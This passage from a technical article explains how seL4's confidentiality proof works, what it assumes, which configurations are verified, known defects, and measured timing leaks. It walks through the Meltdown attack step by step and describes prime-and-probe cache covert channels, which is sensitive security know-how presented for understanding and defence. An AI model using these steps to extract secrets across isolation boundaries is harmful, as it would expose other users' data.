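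Applying the condition with PSched in place of P shows that s′ and t′ still agree on the scheduler. No ordinary partition may send information to PSched, so the requirement about the running partition applies only if the scheduler itself is running, and then it just repeats same(PSched, s, t). The condition therefore gives same(PSched, s′, t′), so the same partition runs next in both executions.

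Let Q be any partition in sources(n, s′, P), the set of partitions that may still influence P in the remaining n steps. Q was already in sources(n + 1, s, P), so s and t agree on Q. If the running partition may send information to Q, it can influence P through Q, so it is also in sources(n + 1, s, P), and s and t agree on it too. The condition requires nothing more for Q, so same(Q, s′, t′) holds.

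(Strictly, the definition of sources asks about every state that the system might reach in the first step, not only s′. This makes no difference. The set depends only on the scheduler's state, which is the same after every possible step from s.)

When no steps remain, the only source is P itself. The two runs therefore agree on P, as nonleakage requires.

In the earlier chain, P1 may send notifications to P2, and P2 to P3. Suppose P2 takes its step before P1, and P1 holds a different secret in each of two runs. P2 and P3 start out the same in both runs, so P3 is still the same after P2's step. P1 is not allowed to send information to P3, so the condition keeps P3 the same after P1's step too, even though P1 differs between the runs. If P1 goes first instead, it is among the sources of P3, so nonleakage does not cover runs in which P1 differs.

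None of this is specific to seL4. In Data61's *Noninterference_Base* (2020), the proof file for the general theory, the induction takes fewer than 20 lines, plus some short lemmas. The theory assumes that running a system for many steps amounts to running it one step at a time. Not every formal model has this property, but the models of seL4's specification and C code do.

Nonleakage also implies confidentiality-u. With only one step to go, the sources of P are P itself and the running partition, if that partition may send information to P. Nonleakage for a single step is then the same statement as confidentiality-u, so the two are equivalent. If some step from two reachable states violates confidentiality-u, nonleakage is therefore false, and the team would have to change the kernel, the policy or the assumptions about how people set up the system before they could prove it.

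### Which partition is running

Murray and colleagues still had to show that every step of seL4 satisfies the condition. They split the proof into two cases, according to whether the running partition may send information to P.

If it may not, and P is an ordinary partition, the integrity theorem shows that the step doesn't change P. The states s and t agree on the scheduler, so the same partition is running in both, and the step leaves P unchanged in both. Since P's contents are the same in s and t, they are also the same in s′ and t′.

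This argument doesn't work if P is the scheduler. According to a comment in Data61's file, if no ordinary partition's step changed the scheduler's state, the scheduler would never run again. That state determines which partition runs next, so the same partition would keep running forever. For the scheduler, the team proved the weaker result that its state changes in the same way in both runs. Only the position in the interrupt stream changes, and it ends at the same timer interrupt in both runs.

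Most of the work went into the remaining case, in which the running partition may send information to P. The two states then agree on both the running partition and P, and the team had to show that the kernel brings in no information from anywhere else. For most system calls, this meant showing that the kernel reads only from the running partition's extent, so it reads the same data and therefore does the same thing in both runs.

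This case also includes the scheduler's steps, since the scheduler may send information to every partition. When the kernel switches partitions, the new one must find nothing left over from the old one. On Arm, all seL4 threads shared a page of memory called the globals frame, which held information about the running thread. The page in effect moved from partition to partition at every switch, so a leftover value there would have been a storage channel. The team proved that the kernel leaves nothing behind in this page, in the processor registers it saves and restores, or in other shared resources such as the idle thread.

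### Comparing two runs of the same code

Ordinary program proofs deal with one execution at a time, but confidentiality-u compares two. For the 2012 paper, Murray and colleagues developed rules that let them make this comparison separately for each function in the specification. For a function f, the typical claim is:

if s and t both satisfy a precondition C and agree on the relevant partitions, then f returns the same value in both runs, and the resulting states still agree on those partitions.

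For example, if f reads a region of user memory, C might require that region to belong to a partition on which s and t agree. The team couldn't establish this from a fixed list of who owns which memory, because what a thread may read depends on its current memory mappings.

These claims are easy to combine. If f runs first and g then uses its result, g starts with the same input in both runs because f returns the same value in both. One can therefore prove the claim for f and g separately, then show that f leaves a state satisfying g's precondition. That last step involves only one execution at a time, so the team's existing methods could handle it.

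The team's existing automatic tool for proofs about single executions could apply the new rules without modification. It worked well for functions that read no confidential data, which are the vast majority. By the time of the 2012 paper, the team had proved confidentiality for 98% of the functions in the specification, in under 15 person-months.

Notifications needed more manual work. When P1 signals a notification in P2, the kernel has to read that notification, which lies outside P1's extent. If a thread of P2 is waiting on it in one run but not in the other, the kernel wakes a thread only in the first. The two executions then read different values and run different code, so the simple rules don't apply.

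When P1 sends P2 a notification, the kernel may use the notification's state but mustn't reveal any of it to P1. The team therefore had to prove that the outcome looks the same to P1 whatever state the notification is in. They used a more general rule that compares two different pieces of code, whose results may differ. A person has to work out how the results relate, and Murray and colleagues counted these proofs among the hardest in the project. The proofs are needed to show that a notification is a one-way signal, because sending one could otherwise tell P1 whether P2 was waiting for it.

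### Deleting a shared object

One kernel operation violated the condition in a way that nobody on the team had explicitly considered. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so the effect of deleting a capability depends on whether another program still has one.

In the two-partition system, let N be the notification that belongs to P2 and that P1 may signal. Compare two states, in both of which P1 is about to delete its capability for N:

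| | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| P1's contents | include a capability for N | identical to those in s |
| P2's capabilities for N | one | none |
| Effect of P1's deletion | only P1's capability disappears | the kernel deletes N as well |

The two states agree on P1 and on the scheduler. Both can satisfy the same access-control policy, since the policy only sets an upper limit on rights and P2 need not hold every capability it allows. Because P1 is the running partition, the condition requires P1's contents to be the same in both states after the deletion.

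To carry out the deletion, however, the kernel has to check whether another capability for N exists. The result depends on P2 and changes what the kernel does next, so the proof for this step fails. A malicious program in P2 could try to exploit this to send P1 a bit, by either keeping its capability for N (a 1) or deleting it (a 0). P1 would then delete its own capability and look for signs of what the kernel had done. This would be a storage channel, since P1 wouldn't need a clock, and it would run from P2 to P1, which the policy forbids.

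The team fixed this without changing the kernel, by assuming that whoever sets up the system also creates an extra capability store that no partition can access. This store holds a copy of every capability that crosses from one subject to another. Murray and colleagues call it inert because nobody can use or delete its contents.

With such a copy of P1's capability in place, the deletion has the same effect in s and t. The kernel still checks whether P1 is deleting the last capability for N, but the answer is now always no. The kernel therefore removes P1's capability and leaves N alone, whatever P2 has done with its own capability. The team proved that this arrangement persists once the system has started, and that it makes the step satisfy the condition.

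The drawback is that partitions can't remove the links between them. Murray and colleagues argue that this restriction is natural, since destroying a one-way link would pass information to the programs at both ends. But it rules out systems that need to add or remove links between partitions while running.

### When a correct implementation leaks

So far, the argument covers only the abstract specification. Code can refine its specification and still leak a secret, as the earlier example of a variable set to 0 or 1 showed. Whether confidentiality carries over to the C code therefore depends on the definition of confidentiality.

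A definition of confidentiality that compares only the sets of possible results is too weak. It would accept a system call for random numbers whose specification allows it to return any 32-bit number, since the possible results are the same whatever secrets the other partitions hold. But a programmer could correctly implement that call by returning another partition's 32-bit encryption key.

Confidentiality-u avoids this problem with a stricter condition, which requires P to have the same contents after every possible step from s and every possible step from t. Here s and t may be the same state. If the call can return 4 or 7 from that state, the caller's contents can differ afterwards, so the specification violates the condition. A specification that satisfies the condition therefore can't leave open any choice whose outcome a partition could see. This excludes even a call whose result an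 implementation would make truly random, because the specification alone doesn't guarantee that randomness.

This condition makes the transfer to the code simple. It covers every state the specification can reach and every step from those states. The code's reachable states and steps are all among them, so the condition also holds for the code. *Confidentiality Proof*, the guide to the proof's files, describes how the result passes to the C code through the same two refinement proofs as before, one for the intermediate specification and one for the code.

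### Removing the free choices

The specification as it stood in 2009 didn't meet this standard. According to Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs* (2012), it left implementation choices open in three main places:

- which thread runs next;
- the order in which the kernel hands out address-space identifiers, numbers that the hardware uses to tell address spaces apart;
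- the order in which revoke deletes capabilities.

The scheduler was the clearest problem, because a scheduler that based its choice on a secret was a valid implementation. The order in which revoke deletes capabilities can matter too, because it may stop for an interrupt after deleting only some of them.

The team could have written a second, more definite specification, but about 98% of it would have repeated the first, and they would have had to maintain both. They also had good reason to keep the original, because integrity holds for it whichever ready thread the scheduler picks, so a change to the scheduler's algorithm can't invalidate the integrity proof.

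Matichuk and Murray instead changed about 2% of the specification so that one text could serve both purposes. They inserted a placeholder at each open choice. When allocating an identifier, for example, the original specification allows any free one. The new version chooses from a smaller set supplied by the placeholder, or from all the free identifiers if that set is empty or contains anything that isn't free. Whatever the placeholder contains, the new version allows only choices that the original allowed, so results already proved for the original still hold. Supplying all the free identifiers gives the original specification, while supplying only the one that the C code would take next fixes the choice.

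This saved a great deal of work. The team had to alter only about 1,000 of the roughly 65,000 lines of proof about the specification, which included the proofs of integrity and the kernel's invariants. They could also look up in the code how the kernel made each choice, which is not possible for a processor whose manufacturer keeps its internal workings secret.

A few choices remain open, such as how the kernel matches physical address-space identifiers to the virtual ones it maintains. The proof guarantees that the kernel never reveals these choices to user programs.

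The strict condition also helped the team find leaks. In several places, the C code used data that the specification didn't mention to make a choice that programs could see. The specification represented each as a free choice with a visible outcome, so the proof failed there and the team had to investigate. The theorem therefore also rules out leaks through details of the kernel's memory that exist only in the C code, if the kernel reads them and lets them affect what a partition sees.

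### What the team found

Murray and colleagues reported that some of the channels surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. They had known about others from the start:

| Channel | Known before the proof? | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of shared objects | no | assumed inert copies of all capabilities that cross between subjects |
| Delivery of device interrupts | no | assumed that no partition can use it |
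| Visible choices based on data missing from the specification | no | made the specification more definite |
| Messages whose sender waits for the receiver | yes | treated them as a flow in both directions |
| Scheduling by priority across partitions | yes | added the partition scheduler |

The interrupt channel exists because seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Instead of rewriting that part of the kernel, the team required that the initial thread give no partition a capability for interrupts, so drivers have to poll their devices. Murray and colleagues point out that drivers on other kernels designed for strict separation commonly work this way. But the theorem doesn't apply to a seL4 system in which partitions receive device interrupts.

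The flow rules already allow for the back-channel that messages create, but the team still had to prove that an exchange of messages between two partitions leaks nothing to a third.

None of the surprises led to a repair of the C code. Apart from adding the partition scheduler, which they had expected to need, the team made only one minor change to the code, to simplify verification. Murray and colleagues took this as evidence that the earlier correctness work had left little in the kernel to fix. The small number of changes also reflects their decision to exclude two features, deletion and interrupts, by assumption. The theorem shows that seL4 protects confidentiality when it is configured in a particular way, so whoever sets up the system must ensure that it meets the assumptions about those features.

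### How much work it took

The confidentiality proof came to 27,756 lines of Isabelle, not counting changes to the specification or repairs to earlier proofs. The work took 21 months and about 51 person-months:

- about 26 on the confidentiality proofs themselves;
- about 23 on making the specification more deterministic;
- about 2 on the partition scheduler.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) report in the slides for their conference talk on *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* that each project had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, but the integrity project needed them for only four months.

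Much of the difference comes from determinism. Integrity can hold even when the specification leaves choices open, as long as every option respects the policy. For confidentiality, the team had to remove the visible choices and then prove again that the C code refined the more deterministic specification. Murray and colleagues still thought this was clearly less work than a direct proof about the C code, which they estimated would have taken more than 25 person-years even with the integrity proof already done.

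## What the proofs assume, and how those assumptions have held up

The confidentiality theorem establishes that, if certain conditions hold, a partition's contents depend only on the partitions that may send information to it. Some of these conditions are premises of the theorem, stated in Isabelle. Others concern things outside the formal model, such as the compiler and the processor. If any condition is false, the proof remains valid but may not apply to the actual machine.

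### Premises about the set-up

Murray and colleagues wrote three premises about the configuration into the theorem.

The access-control policy must fit the state at the end of set-up and be well-formed for every subject. Suppose the initial thread mistakenly gives S2 a capability to write to S1's page. The intended policy graph then no longer fits the system. A graph with an extra Write edge from S2 to S1 does fit, but it allows information to flow both ways, so the theorem holds for a policy the designer didn't want.

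Only the timer interrupt may be enabled. If a network card could also interrupt the processor, a partition's step could end at a moment that depends on another partition's traffic, instead of at the next tick.

The proofs also assume that every capability that crosses between subjects has an inert copy. Without them, a partition that deletes a capability could find out whether another partition still has one.

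The kernel preserves all three conditions once they hold, so they need to be established only at the end of set-up. This makes them much easier to check than a property of every system call.

### Assumptions outside the logic

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list of the other assumptions, each of which can fail in a different way.

If the compiler or linker introduces an error, the processor runs a different program from the one in the proof. Heiser (2026) points out that GCC, the compiler used for seL4, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so even a correct compiler could give the code a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

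The kernel contains some assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling the hardware. An error there could give one thread another thread's register contents. This code also manages the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations from a program's addresses to physical memory. If the kernel removes a page from a program's address space but leaves the old translation in the TLB, the program can keep using the page. The proofs assume that such operations work and have no effect on the kernel's behaviour.

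About 1,200 lines of boot code run before the initial thread starts. If this code handed out the kernel's own data as untyped memory, the invariants would be false from the beginning and none of the later proofs would apply. The seL4 team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to an executable specification, not to the C code.

The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modelled. Radiation, overclocking or tampering can break this assumption, and so can software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. A malicious program could use this to change memory it has no right to write, in which case, Heiser says, "all bets are off".

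Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. Page tables confine programs but not the device, so a driver could make a disk controller overwrite the kernel. The proofs therefore require that no such devices are present or that they don't misbehave, which in practice means verifying their drivers. Many machines have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but the verified configurations don't yet model it. Even without DMA, on some architectures a driver can halt the system by writing to a read-only device register.

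The confidentiality proof also assumes that programs get information only from the registers and readable memory in the model. If two partitions could use the same external device, they might exchange data through it, and the theorem wouldn't rule that out.

The assumption about virtual memory is partly proved. The kernel uses virtual memory itself, so a mistake in the page tables could change what its own code reads. The team proved conditions meant to prevent this, but Isabelle doesn't check that the set of conditions is complete, and the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that human error is possible here.

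Finally, the proofs depend on Isabelle and its logic being sound. Isabelle checks every proof step with a small core program, and independently written checkers can recheck an exported proof. Murray and colleagues consider errors in the proof itself a non-issue in practice. The Foundation likewise advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

### Checking the compiler's output

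Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). They built tools that check the machine code GCC produces for seL4, rather than verifying GCC itself, and anyone can repeat the check after recompiling the kernel.

The check works function by function. One tool, based on the theorem prover HOL4 and a formal model of the Arm instruction set, translates the machine instructions into a mathematical description of what they do. Isabelle produces a description of the C function in the same form. Automatic solvers then search for an input on which the two could behave differently. If there is none, the machine code refines the C function. The comparison can ignore inputs that cause undefined behaviour in C, because the correctness proof already shows that they never occur.

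Refinement preserves the security properties, so they also hold for the binary. The seL4 Foundation notes that the solvers used to check the binary, Z3 and SONOLAR, offer somewhat less assurance than Isabelle. In 2013 the check handled all the verified C functions at GCC's first optimisation level and most of them at the second. It does not cover the assembly code, so the correctness of that code remains an assumption.

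Compiler errors have affected code that runs on seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixes a case where GCC 14.2 miscompiled the call that a RISC-V program uses to give up the processor. That call is part of the library that programs use, and the kernel's binary check doesn't cover that library.

### Starting in the right state

The seL4 team has also reduced the risk of a wrong initial configuration with a start-up program that builds a system from its capDL description. The seL4 Foundation says this program provably produces a system that conforms to the description, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists verified initialisation for only one configuration, that of a 32-bit Arm board called the Sabre Lite.

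That wording goes further than the 2014 proof, which covered only a model of the program. The capDL proofs were still incomplete in 2025, so anyone who needs assurance about the program's C code still has to inspect or verify it.

A correct start-up program will also reproduce any mistake in the capDL description, such as a stray capability from S2 to S1's page. But a reviewer can look for the mistake in a fixed description before the machine starts, instead of tracing what a program did with its capabilities.

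### Registers missing from the model

The confidentiality proof can miss a leak through a register that exists in the processor but appears in neither the model nor the kernel's code.

Murray and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of someone moving seL4 to a new processor with additional registers and forgetting to clear them when the kernel switches partitions. One partition could leave a value in such a register and the next could read it. This would be a storage channel rather than a timing channel, yet the proof might still succeed because the kernel never reads the register. The leak would violate the assumption that the hardware matches the model.

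In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation fixed a similar problem in seL4 itself, involving PAR_EL1, an Arm register that holds the result of an address translation. The kernel didn't switch the register properly between threads in hypervisor mode, which lets seL4 run whole guest operating systems. If a guest wrote to the register and was switched out before reading it back, another guest could overwrite the value. Ordinary programs were unaffected because only threads with a guest kernel's privileges could access the register.

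The fault had been present on 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0. It affected verified configurations because the proofs assume correct context switching. The integrity proof for 64-bit Arm was already complete by then, and its theorem was true of the model, but one guest could still change another's register on the real machine. The Foundation rated the severity as medium and described the effect as a limited loss of integrity. Two cooperating guests could presumably also have used the register to communicate.

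Registers like these have become more important as the proofs have expanded. In a talk about Proofcraft's work, Barry (2026) explained that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm had to deal with two new kinds of object: virtual processors for guest systems and the state of the floating-point unit. The kernel loads both into physical registers, where they can remain after it switches to another thread. Proofcraft needed new proof techniques because showing that the objects in memory stay unchanged isn't enough, and these techniques cover only the registers included in the model.

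### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

Only particular builds of seL4 are verified. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick warns that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily a verified kernel, and that a system running a verified kernel is not necessarily verified as a whole.

The table shows the status as of late 2026. "MCS" (mixed-criticality systems) refers to the newer real-time scheduler, which can strictly limit each task's processor time.

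| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | yes, since 2026 | no | no | no |
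| 32-bit and 64-bit Arm with MCS | in progress | no | no | no |
| Multicore | in progress | no | no | no |

The binary column follows *Verification Status of Time Protection and Microkit-based OS Services* (Sison, 2024), which lists the binary proof only for Armv7, a 32-bit version of Arm, and for RISC-V. On 64-bit Arm, the newest of the security proofs therefore still assumes that the compiler is correct.

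The table's rows leave out some smaller differences. For example, the 32-bit Arm configuration with all four proofs has no floating-point support. On Arm, the correctness proof covers the "fast path", which is code optimised for the most common messages between programs, but the verified x86 configuration leaves it out. Changing the board can also matter, because a proof applies to a particular platform. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* includes a project to make the proofs easier to transfer between platforms, and that project already supports all of seL4's Arm platforms.

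Verification of the real-time scheduler is ahead of schedule on RISC-V. In March 2026, Heiser expected it to finish in 2027, but by July Proofcraft had completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V and was working on 64-bit Arm. The new scheduler's security properties still need separate proofs.

Multicore systems remain the largest gap. All the proofs assume that the kernel runs without interference, but a second core could change a value between the kernel's two reads of it in the same system call. Lewis (2024), in *seL4® Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, therefore qualified seL4's title as the most highly assured kernel with "only when running on a single core". The developers plan to verify a multikernel first, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4, and the roadmap schedules this for the third quarter of 2028. Until then, anyone who wants the proofs to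 apply has to leave all but one core unused.

### The record of defects

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the functional correctness proof was finished in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof was finished. This record spans more than 15 years, including over a decade of continuous deployment and hundreds of tests for every code change. The Foundation also reports small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, including the boot code, and in the proofs' assumptions about compilers and hardware.

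The release notes give some of the more serious cases:

| Fixed | Effect | Where | Covered by proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | kernel crash when passing an interrupt to a virtual processor | Arm, hypervisor mode with several cores | no, unverified configuration |
| July 2024 | kernel crash during cache maintenance | 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | no, unverified configuration |
| November 2025 | kernel crash through faulty records of virtual processors | x86 with virtual machines | no, unverified configuration |
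| July 2026 | attacker's code runs with full kernel privileges | 64-bit x86 with virtual machines | no, unverified configuration |
| July 2026 | kernel crash during cache maintenance | 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | verified configuration, but assumed code |
| July 2026 | one guest can overwrite another's PAR_EL1 register | Arm, hypervisor mode | verified configuration, but assumed code |

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) give the details of the first and third cases. The November 2025 defect dated back to version 4.0.0.

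The crash on 32-bit Arm is the most instructive, because it affected the configuration with the most complete set of proofs. A program could map a page and then remove the page table that contained the mapping, which left its capability for the page out of date. If the program then used that capability to request cache maintenance, the kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped. The processor therefore raised a fault while the kernel was running, and the whole system crashed.

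The correctness proof implies that the kernel never crashes, but it assumes that cache operations are harmless, and in this case they weren't. The defect was in every earlier version, and the seL4 Foundation rated it as critical. Systems built with seL4's two standard frameworks don't give their components the capabilities needed for the attack, but any component with untyped memory could have created threads with those capabilities. The developers had fixed the corresponding fault on 64-bit Arm two years earlier, when Gerwin Klein (2024) confirmed on the mailing list that it went back to version 5.0.0.

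Knowing which code the proof covers helps people look for faults, even if it matters little to someone whose machine has crashed. They can concentrate on the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware interface instead of the 10,000 lines of verified C. The developers audited these parts for version 17.0.0, later in 2026, and the seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues fixed in that release.

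The record comes from seL4's own developers, who also decide what counts as verified code. Still, a similar pattern appears in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Researchers spent about six processor-years testing it with randomly generated programs. The early 2011 version was the only compiler they tested for which they found no wrongly translated program.

### What programs need to know about the kernel

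Zero defects in verified code means that nobody has found a case where the code departs from its specification. Programmers usually rely on the English reference manual rather than the specification, and nobody has yet proved that the specification does everything the manual describes.

The gap became visible when researchers tried to verify programs that run on seL4. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of the Microkit, a small library for building systems with a fixed structure. Researchers had verified the loop in which it waits for and handles messages, but they had to assume that seL4's system calls behave in certain ways. They wrote these assumptions as Hoare triples. The triple {P} call {Q} means that if P is true before the call, Q is true when it returns.

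For example, a program calls Recv to collect a signal. If a signal is already waiting, P might be that the signal is waiting, and Q that the program has received it and nothing else the program can see has changed. The kernel handles the call in a single visit, so the team can prove the triple by examining that visit. Even this simple case required new lemmas, more specific than those in the existing proofs.

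If no signal is waiting, the kernel suspends the program and runs another. The refinement proof describes this step correctly, but from the program's point of view the call hasn't returned yet. To prove the triple, one has to join three parts:

1. The program calls Recv, and the kernel suspends it.
2. Other programs make any finite number of unrelated calls, and interrupts may arrive.
3. Another program sends the signal, and the kernel lets the first program continue.

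The second part is difficult because it can contain almost anything, and the proof has to show that none of it disturbs the state that matters to the waiting program. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had attempted this for a call that waits on another program, though CertiKOS, another verified kernel project, had dealt with a call that waits for device input or output.

By 2026, Sison's group had almost finished the proofs for some motivating cases and planned to continue with the other system calls that the Microkit uses. Until those proofs exist, anyone who verifies a program on seL4 has to assume how the system calls behave. This limits what one can prove about whether the programs in a system work correctly, but it doesn't weaken the isolation theorems, which hold whatever the programs do.

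### Attacks on aircraft

Professional attackers have tested seL4-based systems under HACMS, a programme on high-assurance military systems run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. One test vehicle was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

Hartnett, in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), reported that a team of attackers could easily have taken over the helicopter when the project began. The engineers then divided its software into partitions. In 2015 the attackers got six weeks, starting with access to one part of the computer system. They failed to break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

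*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a February 2017 flight in which rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the helicopter's mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft. At the 2021 DEF CON conference, DARPA invited hackers to "steal this drone". According to Heiser, nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

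These trials test what the kernel proofs leave open, including whether the engineers drew the boundaries between partitions in sensible places and gave each partition the right capabilities. The comparison with the original helicopter also suggests that the new design made a real difference. But Little Bird's engineers changed much more than the kernel, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

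A failed attack also provides little evidence about attacks that nobody tried. Six weeks is short compared with the life of an aircraft, and the cache-maintenance crash went unfixed through years of testing and deployment. The attackers on Little Bird were trying to interfere with its operation. A program that passed a secret to another partition through the cache would have left the helicopter flying normally, so the results would have been the same.

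### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attacks that obtained secrets through this kind of hidden state. Both exploit the fact that a fast processor may execute instructions before it has determined whether the program should reach them. If the program should not have reached them, the processor discards their results. The registers and memory end up as the instruction set prescribes, but the cache may still contain data that the discarded instructions loaded.

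Meltdown worked mainly on Intel processors. Operating systems commonly kept the kernel's memory mapped in every program's address space and relied on the processor to refuse access. An attack on one secret byte went roughly like this:

1. The program removes an array of 256 widely spaced entries from the cache.
2. It tries to read a byte of kernel memory, which it has no right to do.
3. Before the processor acts on the violation, it passes the byte to the next instructions. They use its value, say 83, to choose which array entry to load.
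4. The processor then discards the results and reports the violation, but entry 83 is now in the cache.
5. The program times a read of each entry. Entry 83 is fast, so the secret byte is 83.

The program never receives the byte in a register, and the page tables are correct. If the kernel maps all physical memory for its own use, as many kernels did, the program can repeat these steps to read every other program's data.

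Spectre instead makes the victim's own code read the secret. In one version, the attacker trains the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses which way a program will go, so that the victim briefly runs instructions it would normally skip, such as a read beyond the end of an array. A stricter permission check wouldn't help, because the victim is allowed to read that memory. Again, the secret affects which data ends up in the cache, and the attacker recovers the secret by timing memory accesses.

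It is debatable whether these count as hardware errors under the assumption list. The instruction set doesn't specify timing or cache contents, so a processor vulnerable to Spectre can still follow it exactly. The assumption that the model includes every relevant channel fails more clearly. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that this assumption is false and says it matters only for confidentiality. Functional correctness and integrity still hold under both attacks, because neither lets a program change anything it shouldn't.

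Meltdown didn't refute any theorem about seL4. There was no confidentiality theorem for x86, and the theorem for other processors excludes timing channels. But the attacks showed that this exclusion could leave more data exposed than one might have thought before 2018. Meltdown could read memory whose owner was doing nothing, whereas earlier timing leaks might have seemed useful only for learning about a victim's pattern of memory accesses or receiving data that a program was deliberately sending.

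seL4 gained protections against both attacks on x86 in version 9.0.0, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* marks both as unverified. Such protections stop particular ways of getting a secret into the cache. Two programs that share a cache can still signal to each other with perfectly ordinary memory accesses, and no processor has to guess wrong for that to work.

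## Measured timing leaks on seL4

The proofs can't establish how much information one partition can pass to another by slowing it down, so the seL4 researchers measured this leakage. They ran a sender and a receiver in turn on the same processor core and recorded how much of the sender's signal the receiver could recover.

The confidentiality proof made these experiments easier to interpret. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) points out that seL4 has no storage channels, so any signal that gets through must come through a timing channel. The kernel also adds very little noise, which makes small leaks easier to detect.

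### Prime-and-probe

Most of the experiments used a technique called prime-and-probe. A cache consists of many small sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set can hold it. Two programs whose data belongs in the same set can push each other's data out. The technique has three steps:

1. The receiver primes the cache by reading enough of its own data to fill every set.
2. The sender runs. To send the number s, it reads enough of its own data to fill the first s sets, which pushes out what the receiver had there.
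3. The receiver probes the cache by reading its data again and timing this. The more sets the sender has filled, the longer it takes.

The technique also works on other hidden state. To signal through the TLB, for example, the sender reads from s different pages.

### Measuring a leak in bits

A single timing rarely tells the receiver for certain what the sender sent. The researchers therefore send each input many times and record the results in a channel matrix, which gives the probability of each output for each input. Suppose the sender sends 0 or 1 equally often and the receiver reads it correctly 90% of the time:

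| | Sender sends 0 | Sender sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver reads 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Receiver reads 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The mutual information M is the average number of bits the receiver learns per trial:

M = Σ p(i) · p(o|i) · log₂( p(o|i) / p(o) ), summed over all inputs i and outputs o.

Here p(i) is the probability of input i, p(o|i) is the entry in the matrix, and p(o) is the overall probability of output o. In the example, both outputs have an overall probability of 0.5, so

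M = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A receiver would get 1 bit per trial if it always read correctly and none if it guessed. Multiplying M by the number of trials per second gives the channel's rate, which is about 177 bits per second at 333 trials per second. At that rate, a 1,024-bit encryption key would leak in about six seconds.

Some of the papers instead report capacity, the highest M a sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each input. In this example, capacity equals M.

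### Telling a leak from chance

With a limited number of trials, M is usually above zero even if nothing leaks, because two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. To account for this, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, randomly reassign the recorded outputs to inputs, which destroys any real connection between them, and calculate M again. From 100 such shuffles they calculate M0, the upper limit of the values compatible with no leak at 95% confidence. If the original M is greater than M0, they conclude that there is a leak.

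M alone can therefore be misleading. In one test on an Intel processor, M was 50.5 thousandths of a bit and M0 was 3.7, so there was a leak. In another test, on an Arm processor, M was higher at 62.2, but M0 was 73.5, so the data contained no evidence of a leak.

A test that finds no leak does not show that none exists. The leak could be too small to detect with the number of trials run, or it could appear only with a sender that nobody has tried. Running more trials makes smaller leaks detectable, but the number needed can become very large. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Last Mile* that detecting a leak of 10 bits per second on one of their processors would take 32,000 trials for each of more than 32,000 possible inputs.

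### Six processors and two countermeasures

Cock and colleagues spent about 2,000 hours over a year collecting data on six processors released between 2005 and 2012. Their receiver counted how many cache lines, the small blocks in which a cache stores data, it could touch before its turn ended. The more of the receiver's data the sender had pushed out of the cache, the fewer lines the receiver could touch. The kernel's regular switches between threads served as the clock, so removing a program's access to timers wouldn't have stopped the leak.

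Instruction-based scheduling, one of two countermeasures tested against the cache channel, ends a turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. A receiver slowed by cache misses therefore gets a longer turn and touches the same number of cache lines. Implementing this on Arm took only 18 changed lines of code, but it works only if the receiver has no other clock, which rules out access to a network and many devices.

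Cache colouring gives the two partitions memory pages that map to disjoint parts of the cache, so neither can push out the other's data. It lets programs keep access to clocks. Colouring doesn't work for the small first-level (L1) caches, so the kernel has to flush those whenever it switches partitions.

The table gives the measured leaks in bits per second. The numbers in brackets are thresholds like M0 but stricter, because Cock and colleagues simulated 1,000 leak-free channels and took the highest result.

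| Processor | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 (Arm, 2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 (0.02) | 7.1 (3.8) |
| E6550 (Intel, 2007) | 1,500 | 9.5 (11) | 76 (42) |
| DM3730 (Arm, 2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 (0.26) | 1.7 (0.9) |
| AM3358 (Arm, 2011) | 1,600 | 0.6 (0.32) | 5.0 (2.7) |
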